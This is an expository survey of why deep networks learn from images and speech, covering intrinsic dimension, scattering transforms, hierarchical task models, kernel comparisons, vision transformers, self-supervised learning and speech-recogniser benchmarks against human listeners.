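The result depends on the subset being large. If it contains only two or three bits, the signal is far stronger and networks do learn it. It also helps if the function includes simpler terms that the network can learn first. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of several bits is their product. Danhofer and colleagues describe "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can find x₁ first because it correlates with the answer by itself, and having x₁ makes x₁x₂ easier to find. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler terms to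 start from. Researchers have proved that gradient descent learns staircase-like functions efficiently in suitably designed networks.

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied whether gradient descent can learn the functions in the depth theorems. They used fractal patterns, which have finer features inside coarse ones, so a deep network can represent them compactly and a shallow one can't. If the coarse features determined the answer for many of the examples, gradient descent could learn those features first and then refine. If nearly all the examples depended on the finest details, training was likely to fail, because no coarse approximation did better than guessing. They conjectured that, in general, a deep network can learn a function only if a shallower one can already do somewhat better than chance.

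The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces is a bad case for training. Any wide stretch of the line contains about as many 1s as 0s, so small changes to a network whose output starts out nearly straight barely reduce its error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't show that training will find the compact deep network.

### Slow variations first

In 2019 Nasim Rahaman and colleagues measured which frequencies in a function a network learns first. They trained a network with six layers of 256 rectifiers on 200 samples from a sum of ten sine waves, which had between 5 and 50 cycles over the input interval. The network learned the slowest waves first and the fastest last, even when the fast waves had larger amplitudes. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias.

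A network trained to store one photograph, with a pixel's position as input and its colour as output, produces a blurred picture. The function has only two inputs but varies a great deal, which is the situation Bengio and LeCun warned about, and depth alone doesn't fix it. In 2020 Matthew Tancik and colleagues got sharp pictures by first converting the position into sines and cosines at many frequencies, so that the target varied slowly as a function of the new inputs.

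Spectral bias can also help. Noise in the training data varies quickly, so a network that learns slow variations first picks up the real pattern before it starts to fit the noise. In this respect, deep networks behave more like learners that favor smooth functions than their theoretical capacity suggests.

### Variation as a reason for depth

Bengio and his co-authors used parity as the standard example of a highly varying function that local kernel machines can't handle. Deep networks trained in the usual way can't learn parity over a large, unknown subset of bits either. So the amount of variation can't explain why deep networks succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

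The argument against local learners still holds, because it requires only that the answer change many times between stored examples. The argument for depth also requires the variation to come from simple parts that combine, since otherwise extra layers have nothing to reuse. There must also be a rough version of the answer that is better than guessing, since otherwise gradient descent cannot begin to improve.

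Speech and image recognition do seem to have approximate solutions that shallow networks can learn. On telephone calls, Seide's network with one hidden layer was much worse than the one with seven, but it did nearly as well as a well-tuned system of Gaussian mixtures. Urban's shallow student networks classified as many as 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where chance is 10 per cent. For the parity of 30 bits, the corresponding accuracy is 50 per cent, which is chance.

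## The structure that makes images and sound learnable, 2008 to 2026

Real networks learn from photographs far better than the curse of dimensionality would allow if they relied on smoothness alone. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, cite measurements in which the error of convolutional networks on ImageNet falls as P^(−0.3) to P^(−0.5), where P is the number of training examples. Halving the error therefore takes between four and ten times as many examples. Photographs must have some regularity beyond smoothness, and researchers have proposed and tried to measure several candidates.

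### How many ways a photograph can vary

One structure that may make images learnable is low intrinsic dimension. In 2008 Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues found this in 3-by-3-pixel patches of photographs. After they evened out brightness and contrast, seven dimensions remained, but the high-contrast patches mostly lay close to a two-dimensional surface. Moving along this surface in one direction rotates the pattern, and moving in the other turns an edge into a thin line.

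Whole photographs need a less direct method. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used one that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had devised, which depends only on distances between neighbours. On a line, searching twice as far finds twice as many points. On a sheet it finds four times as many, and on a surface of m dimensions 2ᵐ times as many. When m is large, most neighbours therefore lie near the edge of the search area, at almost the same distance. If T₁ to Tₖ are the distances from a picture to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

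m = (k − 1) / [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)].

Neighbours at distances 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 give an estimate of 1.3, and neighbours at 8, 9, 9.5 and 10 give 7.9. Pope and colleagues averaged 1/m over all the pictures in a collection and inverted the result:

| Collection | Numbers per picture | Estimate from 3 neighbours | Estimate from 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
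| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of these collections, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial pictures. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a realistic picture. Fixing all but ten of the numbers at zero limits the pictures to ten dimensions, because the layers of a network can bend and stretch a surface but can't add a dimension to it. With ten free numbers, the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs settled near 10. The method did worse when more numbers were free. Here are its estimates from 10,000 pictures and 20 neighbours:

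| Free numbers | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2.2 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimates for 8 and 16 are impossibly high, and the estimate stops rising beyond 64. ImageNet has over a million pictures, so its estimate may not level off at the same point, but it is safer to read 43 as a lower bound. When the researchers added noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to the CIFAR-10 pictures, the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. Three other methods put the dimension of the original CIFAR-10 pictures at 7, 11 and 96.

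The researchers then tested whether the dimension affects learning by training networks to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. Networks needed more training pictures when more of the 128 numbers were free to vary. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference, but this was a weak test because the enlargement only copied existing pixels. Among datasets of real pictures, those with higher estimated dimension also mostly needed more examples, but the pattern was less consistent.

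Low intrinsic dimension isn't enough to explain why images are learnable, even if the estimates are right. By the standard formula, local averaging needs about 10¹² examples in 26 dimensions, and 6 × 10¹⁸ in 43, to match the accuracy it gets from 100 examples in one dimension. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has 1.2 million.

### One surface, many surfaces or none

A single surface has the same dimension everywhere, which is implausible for pictures because, for example, an 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. It's also hard to turn a 2 into an 8 gradually without passing through shapes that are neither. Brown, Caterini and colleagues propose in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) that each class has roughly its own surface, with its own dimension, and that there are gaps between the classes.

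Brown and colleagues tested whether the set of real pictures has gaps, using picture generators that transform one connected cloud of random numbers. Such a generator can't produce a set of pictures with gaps, so if the gaps exist, a separate generator for each class should do better than one for all classes. They gave both arrangements the same amount of computing and scored how far the statistics of the generated pictures were from those of real ones, where lower is better. On MNIST, a single generator scored 19.1 and ten generators with one digit each scored 13.5. Ten generators trained on random tenths of the data scored 23.7, so the gain didn't come from having more weights. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training pictures in each of its 100 classes, separate generators did much worse than one, probably for lack of data.

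The estimated dimension also differed between classes in every dataset except one of house numbers. Networks tended to make more mistakes on the CIFAR-100 classes with higher estimated dimension, but the correlation with accuracy was only about −0.25, so dimension accounts for roughly 6 per cent of the variance in accuracy between classes.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, cast doubt on the idea that pictures lie on low-dimensional surfaces. They trained a network on ImageNet pictures to estimate how probable any grey-scale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is. The network learns by removing noise from pictures, since the best correction to a noisy picture points towards more probable ones. A second training objective, about how probability changes with the amount of noise, makes the probabilities of different pictures comparable.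 Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 pictures gave nearly the same probability to each picture. The estimates therefore depend little on which pictures a network was trained on, though both networks could share an error that comes from their design.

The most probable test picture was about 10^14,000 times as probable as the least probable one. Small objects on blank backgrounds had high probabilities and dense textures had low ones. Textured pictures still appear in the collection because vastly more of them are possible.

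To estimate the dimension around a single picture, Guth and colleagues added noise of variance t and calculated how much error remained after the network denoised it. If similar pictures lie on a flat sheet of m dimensions, the network can remove the noise that points away from the sheet but not the noise along it. A squared error of about mt then remains, and dividing by t gives m. Over a wide range of noise levels, this estimate varied from almost 0 for some pictures to almost the full 4,096 for others. Guth and colleagues conclude that these dimensions are too high to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

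Their figures and those of Pope and colleagues may both be right, because they describe variation at different scales. Distances between neighbours reflect large-scale variation, since even the closest match to an ImageNet photograph is usually a quite different photograph. Adding a little noise tests the small-scale variation around one picture.

Researchers have also applied neighbour-based estimates to the representations inside networks, and commonly found that the estimate rises through the early layers and then falls. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true dimension can't rise in this way. Almost every standard layer can multiply the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor, and a function with such a limit can't increase the dimension of its input. The rise in the estimates must therefore have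 another source, and the estimates are unreliable even for comparing layers.

### Small deformations

Another regularity is that slightly stretching or bending a picture or a recording rarely changes the right answer. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat looked for a representation Φ with this property built in. If x′ is the picture x after every point u has moved by τ(u), they require

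‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖ × (the largest value of |∇τ|),

where C is a constant and ∇τ measures how quickly the shift changes from place to place. When the whole picture moves by the same amount, ∇τ is zero, so Φ must stay exactly the same. When the picture stretches by 1 per cent, Φ may change by at most C per cent of ‖x‖. Bruna and Mallat did not want Φ to ignore deformations completely, because enough bending turns a 1 into a 7.

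Measuring the strength of each frequency and discarding the timing removes the effect of shifts, but it fails the condition. Suppose a voice with a pitch of 200 hertz plays 1 per cent faster. Its energy at 200 hertz moves to 202, and its energy at 4,000 hertz moves to 4,040. If each peak is 20 hertz wide, the low one still overlaps its old position but the high one doesn't, so a frequency-by-frequency comparison shows a large difference. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, explain that the mel spectrogram, a common input to speech recognisers, avoids this problem by averaging over bands that get wider as the frequency rises. But averaging loses detail, and it loses too much over periods longer than about 25 milliseconds.

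Mallat's scattering transform recovers the lost detail in stages:

1. Filter the signal with wavelets, which are short wave patterns of many sizes and, for pictures, many angles.
2. Keep only the size of each response. Without this step, the positive and negative parts of the response would cancel out in the next one.
3. Average the sizes over a window. The result hardly changes when the signal shifts by much less than the window's width.
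4. Averaging hides how the response varied inside the window, so go back to the result of step 2, filter it with wavelets again, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

With ∗ for filtering, ψ₁ and ψ₂ for two wavelets and φ for the averaging window, the numbers from the second pass are

| |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ.

The second pass distinguishes a steady tone from a pulsing tone with the same average loudness, which look alike after the first. For images, the first pass gives nearly the same numbers as the edge-direction counts that vision researchers had designed by hand, and for sound it gives something close to the mel spectrogram.

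The scattering transform is a convolutional network with fixed filters, so only the classifier on top learns from examples. On MNIST, a Gaussian kernel machine misclassified 0.43 per cent of the test digits when it used the transform's output and 1.40 per cent when it used pixels. The best convolutional network trained without distorted copies misclassified 0.53 per cent. An earlier paper, *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011), reports the best results of its time for small sets of training digits. Andén and Mallat reported the best results of their time for recognising musical genres and for identifying phonemes in TIMIT when the program is given the start and end of each sound. *Joint Time-Frequency Scattering for Audio Classification* (Andén, Lostanlen and Mallat, 2015) applies the second set of wavelets across frequency as well as time, so the output also captures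 energy moving between frequencies, as in the sliding formants of "dee" and "doo".

Learned features were clearly better on photographs of objects. In 2015 Edouard Oyallon and Mallat classified 82 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a scattering design that also allowed for rotation, when trained convolutional networks were already above 90 per cent. Two years later, Oyallon and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on top of a fixed scattering transform. With five guesses per picture, it had an error rate of 11.4 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as a fully trained 18-layer network. So fixed filters can replace the first few layers, and most of the benefit of training comes from the layers above them.

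Trained networks also become less sensitive to deformations. In 2021 Leonardo Petrini and colleagues compared how much a network's output changed when they slightly deformed a picture and when they added random noise of the same size. The two changes had about the same effect before training, but after training, deformations had much less effect than noise in the best networks. Across 15 network designs on CIFAR-10, the error rate was close to 0.2√R, where R is the effect of deformation divided by the effect of noise. The measurements used real photographs, but the correlation can't show that lower sensitivity caused the lower error.

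### Small patches

*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other while distant ones may be nearly independent, and that independent variation doesn't fit a low-dimensional surface. If ten regions of a picture each vary independently in five ways, the whole picture varies in 50 ways. This is no obstacle to learning if the answer depends on each region separately.

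Favero and colleagues worked out how many examples this saves. Their target function is a sum over patches,

f(x) = g(patch 1) + g(patch 2) + …,

where each patch consists of t neighbouring inputs and g is a random function. A number α measures how smooth g is, and if α is above 2, g has a slope everywhere. The learner is a kernel machine that compares two inputs patch by patch instead of as a whole:

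K(x, y) = the average of C(patch i of x, patch j of y) over all positions i and j.

C is an ordinary similarity between patches of s inputs. If s is at least t, and the kernel isn't much rougher than the target, the error falls as P^(−α/s). The exponent doesn't depend on d, the total number of inputs. With α = 1, cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many examples for patches of three inputs and a billion times as many for patches of nine. If s is smaller than t, the error never reaches zero, because the learner can't represent the target.

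The exponent depends on the learner's patch size s, not the target's patch size t. If g uses only three inputs and the learner compares patches of nine inputs, it learns as slowly as if g used all nine, because a fixed kernel cannot adapt to which inputs matter.

They also tested a learner that compares only patches in the same position, so it has to learn g separately at each one. It has the same exponent but needs more examples, by a factor equal to the number of positions. Using the same filter at every position therefore saves examples only by that factor.

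Favero and colleagues derived the exponent with approximate methods from statistical physics and confirmed it in simulations, where it already held with a few hundred examples. On CIFAR-10, kernels with smaller patches learned faster, but this test was less exact because t and α are not known for photographs. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), extends the theory to infinitely wide networks with several layers and finds that these can adapt to the scale of the target.

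A sum over patches also leaves out how the patches are arranged. It would give the same score to a face and to a picture with the same eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places.

### Parts made of smaller parts

In 2024 Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues published the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial classification task in which arrangement matters. Each class consists of parts, each part consists of smaller parts, and there are several interchangeable ways to build everything, which they call synonyms. The model chooses all the rules at random. Here is a small example with two levels:

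| Feature | Ways to build it |
|---|---|
| Class A | PQ or RP |
| Class B | QR or PP |
| Part P | ab or ca |
| Part Q | bb or ac |
| Part R | cb or ba |

To produce an example of class A, the model picks one of A's synonyms, say PQ. It then replaces P with ab or ca, and Q with bb or ac. Choosing ab and bb gives the input "abbb". The learner sees only the letters and the class.

Closeness is misleading here, as it is for the Samoyed and the white wolf. "abbb" and "baca" both belong to class A but differ in all four letters, while "abab" belongs to class B and differs from "abbb" in only one. The first two letters still give some information about the class. Inputs that begin with "cb" or "ba" are always in class A, those that begin with "bb" or "ac" are always in class B, and those that begin with "ab" or "ca" are equally often in either. Synonymous pairs have the same statistics, so a learner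 can group them without being told about P, Q and R. It then only has to learn the four rules for the classes.

In a deeper hierarchy, a few letters say less about the class, because more choices of synonym lie between them. Each extra level multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the connection by m, the number of synonyms. For L levels, deep networks need about

(number of classes) × mᴸ

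examples. Networks with one hidden layer need a number proportional to the number of all possible inputs, which is the number of classes times m^((d−1)/(s−1)) for inputs of length d and s parts per feature. With eight classes, eight synonyms and two parts, and leaving out constant factors, the counts are:

| Levels | Input length | Deep network | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
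| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The number of examples the deep network needs grows as the cube of the input length. In experiments, the deep networks' internal representations stopped responding to swapped synonyms at about the same number of examples that the networks needed to classify new inputs correctly.

Random rules like these nearly always leave some correlation between the letters and the class. Parity is a hierarchy with no such correlation, and gradient descent fails to learn it.

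All synonyms are equally common in the 2024 model, so the error stays high until the network has enough examples and then drops steeply, whereas errors on real photographs fall gradually. In 2025 Cagnetta, Hyunmo Kang and Wyart made some synonyms much more common than others, with the k-th most common one having a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). After P examples, the learner has mostly missed the rules with a frequency below about 1/P. These rules rank beyond P^(1/(1+a)) and together account for about P^(−a/(1+a)) of the data. The error falls in proportion to this share, multiplied by a large constant that depends on the hierarchy. Values of a between 0.43 and 1 would give the exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 observed on ImageNet, but nobody has measured a for photographs. When the task is to predict the next symbol in a string, the frequencies change the details of the error curve but not its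 overall exponent.

These counts hold only for the artificial task, since no one can list the rules that generate photographs. Favero's thesis describes a less direct test on natural data using diffusion models, which generate pictures or text by removing noise step by step. If data are hierarchical, adding noise to an example and removing it again should change small details gradually but change the class abruptly once the noise passes a certain level. Experiments with images and text found such a transition.

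### Fixed and learned similarity

On natural images, researchers can measure what a network gains by learning its features if they compare it with a version that can't change them. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that such a version exists. As the layers of a suitably scaled network get wider, training changes each weight less and less, and in the limit the features stay as they were at the start. The network then behaves like a kernel machine with the kernel

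K(x, y) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₙ) × (∂f(y)/∂θₙ),

where the sum runs over all the weights θₙ. The kernel is large if adjusting the weights to change the output for x also changes the output for y. This neural tangent kernel depends only on the network's design, so it is a fixed measure of similarity.

In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the kernel exactly for convolutional networks and tested it on CIFAR-10. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues built a similar kernel from a simple but better-performing network, leaving out the tangent part. They compared each kernel with an ordinary trained network of the same design:

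| CIFAR-10, correct answers | Fixed kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 11 layers | 77% | 83% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 90% | 96% |

The gap was six points both times, and in the stronger pair the kernel made two and a half times as many errors. The kernels still did far better than a Gaussian kernel on pixels would, because they have the convolutional design built in. Without the final averaging over all positions in the picture, the 2019 kernel got only 66 per cent right.

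More examples helped the kernels only a little. In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies, and their best kernel reached 91.2 per cent accuracy. A kernel machine trained on a million examples has to compare about half a trillion pairs of images. By then, trained networks that had also learned from other image collections were more than 99 per cent accurate.

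The evidence is mixed on whether kernels beat trained networks on very small training sets. Arora and colleagues found in 2020 that a convolutional tangent kernel beat a trained 34-layer network by one to three points with 10 to 640 training images. Shankar and colleagues found that their trained networks beat both kinds of kernel on small sets too. The two groups used different networks, so the result may depend on how well the network suits a small data set.

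## More data and less built-in structure, 2020 to 2026

The convolutional design supplies much of what a network needs to classify small photographs. Convolutional kernels classified about 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, even though their features were fixed. From 2020 on, however, researchers got their best results by replacing most of that design with the transformer and training on far more data. A group at Google had introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text.

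### Pictures as sequences of patches

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a transformer to pictures with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer works like this:

1. Cut the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each.
2. Multiply every patch by the same table of learned weights to get a new list of numbers, and add another learned list that depends only on the patch's position.
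3. Put one extra list, which starts out the same for every picture, in front of the 196.
4. Pass all 197 lists through 12 to 32 blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between the lists, and then a small network processes each list separately.
5. Classify the picture from the final state of the extra list.

For the attention layer, the network computes three shorter lists for each patch i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for the patch is a weighted average of all the values,

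output for i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√D) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√D),

where D is the length of a query. If a query scores 2, 0 and 0 against three keys, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output comes mostly from the patch that matches. A convolutional filter applies fixed weights to the few pixels under it. Attention weights depend on the picture, and a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer. The method needs patches because comparing every pixel with every other would take 2.5 billion comparisons per layer, against about 38,000 for patches.

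Some built-in structure remains, since the patches are squares of neighbouring pixels and the network uses the same weights for every patch in steps 2 and 4. But the position lists initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of a picture from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the network learned this layout. After training, patches near each other had similar position lists, as did patches in the same row or column. In the lowest layers, some attention weights covered only a small area, as a filter does, while others covered most of the picture.

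In a test with five labelled pictures per category, leaving out the position lists lowered accuracy only from 64.2 to 61.4 per cent, although the network then had no record of how the patches were arranged.

### From one million photographs to 300 million

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on three labelled collections, then adjusted them to ImageNet and measured how many photographs they classified correctly with one guess:

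| First trained on | Labelled pictures | 86 million weights | 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT, a private Google collection | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

With 1.3 million training pictures, convolutional networks were a few points more accurate than transformers of similar size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one because it overfitted. With the 303 million pictures in JFT, the order reversed. The largest transformer reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, while a large convolutional network trained on the same labelled pictures reached 87.5 per cent and took about four times as much computing. Another convolutional network, which used the JFT pictures without their labels, reached about 88.5 per cent but took about five times as much computing as the transformer. In a separate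 experiment on random subsets of JFT, a small transformer was much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed at 9 million pictures and better at 90 million.

The crossing point also depended on the training method. In 2021 Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained the 86-million-weight transformer on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1 per cent accuracy instead of 77.9. The gain came largely from heavy augmentation, which blended pairs of photographs, pasted pieces of one into another, erased random rectangles, and distorted colours and shapes. *ViT-5* (2026) credits such training methods with bringing plain transformers level with ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, for a similar amount of computation.

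By 2025 transformers led in vision. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, compared the features of their image model with those of the strongest public rivals, and all the models were vision transformers. They also released ConvNeXt networks, but only as small models trained to copy the large transformer. However, *VisionHOPE* (2026) lists recent convolutional designs that remain competitive, and some transformers restore locality by limiting part of their attention to small windows.

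### Learning without labels

JFT came with labels, but labeling billions of pictures by hand is impractical. The alternative is self-supervised learning, in which the training task is made from the data itself. For example, a model can learn to predict hidden parts of an input, or to produce matching representations for different views of the same input.

DINOv3, which Siméoni and colleagues built at Meta, combines two training tasks. The program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph, and two copies of the network process them: a student, whose weights training adjusts, and a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's recent ones. In the first task, the student learns to match its output for one crop to the teacher's output for another crop of the same photograph. In the second, the program hides some patches from the student, which learns to predict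 the teacher's representation of them. A network could do both by giving the same output for every picture, so the training objective includes further terms that spread the outputs out.

The main model has 6.7 billion weights and trained for a million steps of 4,096 photographs each. A simple linear classifier on its fixed outputs classified about 88 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues had also tried hiding patches and reached 79.9 per cent, four points below the same network trained with labels.

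Long training had a side effect. After about 200,000 steps, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but the model got worse at outlining objects, because the representation of each patch drifted towards a description of the whole picture. The remedy was to compare the similarities between all pairs of patches with those in an earlier version of the model and penalise the difference:

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

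where the rows of X_S are the current patch representations and those of X_G are the earlier ones. This raised the score on a standard outlining test, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 50.3 to 55.7.

For speech, the best-known early example is wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, also developed at Facebook. Convolutional layers turn the raw sound into 49 lists of numbers a second, each covering 25 milliseconds. Training hides about half of these in stretches of roughly 0.3 seconds, and a transformer uses the rest to compute a prediction c for each hidden place. The network then has to pick the true sound unit q out of a line-up with 100 wrong ones, by minimising

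−log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃)/κ) ].

Here sim is a similarity, κ is a constant and the sum runs over all 101 candidates q̃. The wrong units come from other hidden places in the same recording, so the speaker's voice and the room do little to help the model choose the right one.

Baevski and colleagues trained the network on 53,200 hours of audiobooks without transcripts, then on 48 transcribed recordings totalling ten minutes. The system also used a separate language model that had learned from a large amount of text. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, its word error rate was 4.8 per cent on the clean test set and 8.2 per cent on the harder one. The unlabelled recordings made less difference when the network could also learn from all 960 hours of LibriSpeech transcripts, cutting the error from 2.1 to 1.8 per cent on the clean set and from 4.6 to 3.3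 per cent on the harder one.

### Captions and web transcripts

The internet also contains pictures and recordings that come with text. This text is a weak label, since it may be vague, incomplete or wrong, but there is a great deal of it.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text, according to *How many labels do you need?* (2026). One network turns pictures into lists of numbers and another does the same for text. Training makes each picture's list similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions in the same batch. To sort photographs into new categories, a user needs no labelled examples, only a short description of each category. The program picks the description whose list is closest to the photograph's. According to Siméoni and colleagues, the leading caption-based models of 2025 trained on more than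 40 billion picture–text pairs.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, applies the idea to sound. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours (78 years) of transcribed audio from the internet. *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries* (2025) gives more than five million hours for Whisper, which fits its later versions.

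The 2022 model is a standard transformer that takes a mel spectrogram, passes it through two convolutional layers and produces text one piece at a time. Radford and colleagues at first relied on the variety of the recordings and used no augmentation, though they added augmentation for a later version. They filtered the transcripts heavily, removing those in a different language from the speech and those that looked machine-made, such as ones entirely in capitals or without commas. They then trained a first model, ranked the sources by its error rate on them and by their size, and removed the bad ones by hand.

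Many of the web transcripts used to train Whisper give the speaker's name, so early versions of the model added names that were plausible but almost always wrong. A little extra training on transcripts without names fixed this.

Radford and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons between speech recognisers and people had been unfair to people. The best recognisers had reached a 1.4 per cent error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings, compared with a reported human rate of 5.8 per cent, but they had trained on other recordings from the same collection. On other collections, such recognisers made about twice as many errors as a person.

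### A listening test in noise

In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) compared people with speech recognisers on the same noisy recordings. They wanted to know whether recognisers can replace listeners in tests of speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings.

They chose 30 recordings, 11 seconds long on average, in which speakers read several loosely connected sentences. Each recording existed in seven versions: clean, noisy, and noisy with the noise reduced by one of five enhancement programs. Twenty people from varied backgrounds each transcribed three recordings of every kind, which makes 60 transcriptions per version. They could pause and replay, and could mark words as incomprehensible. The score is word accuracy, or 100 per cent minus the word error rate. The table includes the enhancement programs that gave listeners the best and the worst results:

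| Words right | Clean | Noisy | Enhanced by NCSN++M | Enhanced by SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Whisper Base (English) | 97.0% | 85.9% | 82.1% | 68.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |

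Parakeet, a speech recogniser trained on about 120,000 hours of English, made 5 errors per 100 words in noise, while people made more than 14. wav2vec 2.0 was better than people on clean recordings but made twice as many errors in noise. Speech enhancement reduced errors for wav2vec 2.0 and QuartzNet but increased them for people, Parakeet and Whisper. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the newer recognisers had trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on the unusual distortions that enhancement introduces.

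The listeners were not professional transcribers, and they missed 5 per cent of the words even in the clean recordings. Sentences written to cover all the sounds of English also tend to come from a few published lists, so some of them may have been in a recogniser's training data. Neither is likely to explain the whole gap in noise, because people's accuracy fell by almost ten points between the clean and noisy versions and Parakeet's fell by two.

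The test covers one kind of difficulty, background noise. The speakers read in a room without echoes, and the researchers later mixed in noise from WHAM!, a collection of background sound from places such as cafés, restaurants and bars. The noise had 1.8 times the power of the speech in the hardest recordings and a tenth of its power in the easiest. The test does not cover reverberant rooms or a second person talking over the speaker, and such conditions matter in home recordings. Distil-Whisper Large v3, a smaller copy of Whisper, got 93.4 per cent of the words right in the noisy part of the listening test. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports a word error rate of 35 per cent for the same model on videos from cameras that young children wore at home. Nobody tested listeners on those videos in the same way.

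Knowledge of language explains part of the recognisers' advantage. wav2vec 2.0 and QuartzNet choose each letter without considering the letters they have already chosen, whereas Parakeet and Whisper use the text so far to choose what comes next. De Oliveira and colleagues ran all of them without a separate language model. Whisper Base has 74 million weights and wav2vec 2.0 has 317 million, but Whisper Base's accuracy on noisy words was 15 percentage points higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because Whisper also trained on noisy recordings, while wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobooks.

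Baevski and colleagues measured the contribution of language more cleanly by changing only the language model. With ten minutes of transcripts and a smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, a language model that used the previous three words gave a word error rate of 9.1 per cent on clean recordings. A transformer that could use earlier words as well gave 6.9 per cent, about a quarter fewer errors. On the harder recordings, the rate fell from 15.6 to 12.9 per cent. The total contribution of language is larger, since the weaker model also supplied some knowledge of language.

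The same knowledge lets a recogniser write fluent words with little support from the sound. Harrington and colleagues found 69 passages in their recordings of British speakers that no one could make out, and the recogniser, a variant of Whisper, supplied words for 57 of them. In the 2026 test's worst case, Whisper got stuck repeating itself and produced more than 20 errors for every word in the recording. De Oliveira and colleagues counted such cases as zero accuracy because a few of them would otherwise have dominated the averages.

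### What a child has to learn from

Children learn to see and to understand speech from much less. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) estimates that infants hear roughly 600 hours of actual speech while they are first acquiring language. Here is how that compares with the recognisers:

| | Hours | Multiple of the infant's |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | 600 | 1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, without transcripts | 53,200 | 89 |
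| Parakeet | 120,000 | 200 |
| Whisper, 2022 | 680,000 | 1,100 |

The infant's figure is rough, and the machines' recordings include pauses, but the gap is too large for these details to matter. The 2022 study trained wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours and found that its internal representations resembled human brain activity, which is a much weaker result than understanding speech.

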